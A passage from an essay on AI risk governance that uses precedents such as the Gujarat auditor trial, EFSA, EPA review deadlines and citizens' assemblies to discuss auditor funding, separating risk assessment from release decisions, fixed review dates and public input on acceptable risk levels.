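The fee may matter little. Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, it would be small next to Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion a year. Accenture also uses Anthropic's product, which gives it a broader reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better but says neither exists yet.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that a central pool for paying auditors is worth building. Factories there had hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were higher. Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants. For about half of the plants, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors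 were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the funding mattered.

Random assignment would be harder for AI because few groups are qualified. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink the pool further by excluding people who recently worked at a developer. Financial rules also don't cover friendships or the hope of a future job.

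### Separating the assessment from the decision

When the same people estimate a risk and decide what to do about it, they can easily soften an inconvenient estimate, as happened with the early workplace limits. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had set the beryllium limit, partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. After the mad cow disease crisis, the EU created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002 to assess risks, while the European Commission and member governments decided on rules.

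In the BPA case, EFSA could publish an estimate that was very inconvenient for industry because it did not have to write the ban, but the process needed two bodies with enough expertise to understand each other. An AI company could copy this arrangement by having an outside team sign the estimate of a model's risk and its own executives sign the decision to release. Readers would then see when executives had overruled the assessors. Executives could still influence the result by choosing the assessors or the threat scenarios the assessors examine.

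### Fixed review dates

A review date helps prevent limits from going unchanged for decades, as most of OSHA's have since 1971. It also gives outsiders a set time to check for drift. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years, but the agency left its 1978 standard for lead in place for 30 years. The requirement helped mainly because citizens could go to court over it. Environmental groups sued, a court set a timetable, and the EPA cut the limit tenfold in 2008.

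SB 53 requires a yearly review, and OpenAI has promised one at least every 12 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold between yearly reviews. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models, but it can skip this if it plans to release a better model within a month. A company with frequent releases could use that exemption repeatedly. Reviews triggered by a large jump in test scores would keep up better with model progress, but they would create more work for staff and more chances to loosen a limit. Any review can end with a short note that nothing needs to change.

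### Asking the public about risk

None of these safeguards determines how much risk a company should accept. Citizens could help choose that level, as Pickering and Persson proposed for the planetary boundaries. For AI, a citizens' panel might compare limiting the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack to one in 10,000 with limiting it to one in a million, including how much each limit would delay medicines or reduce incomes.

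Opinion polls are a poor basis for setting AI limits. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing development would be good, but a regulator could not derive a numerical limit from either result.

Citizens' assemblies examine issues in more depth, and governments have sometimes acted on their recommendations. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens spent several weekends discussing the country's abortion ban and recommended changing it. Voters repealed the ban in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate assembly's 149 proposals "without filter", but then rejected or weakened many of them. The assembly's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

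Assemblies take months, and whoever picks the experts and frames the options can influence the answer. Assemblies also struggle with questions that cross borders, since an Irish or American panel can't consent to a risk for people in other countries whom a frontier model might harm.
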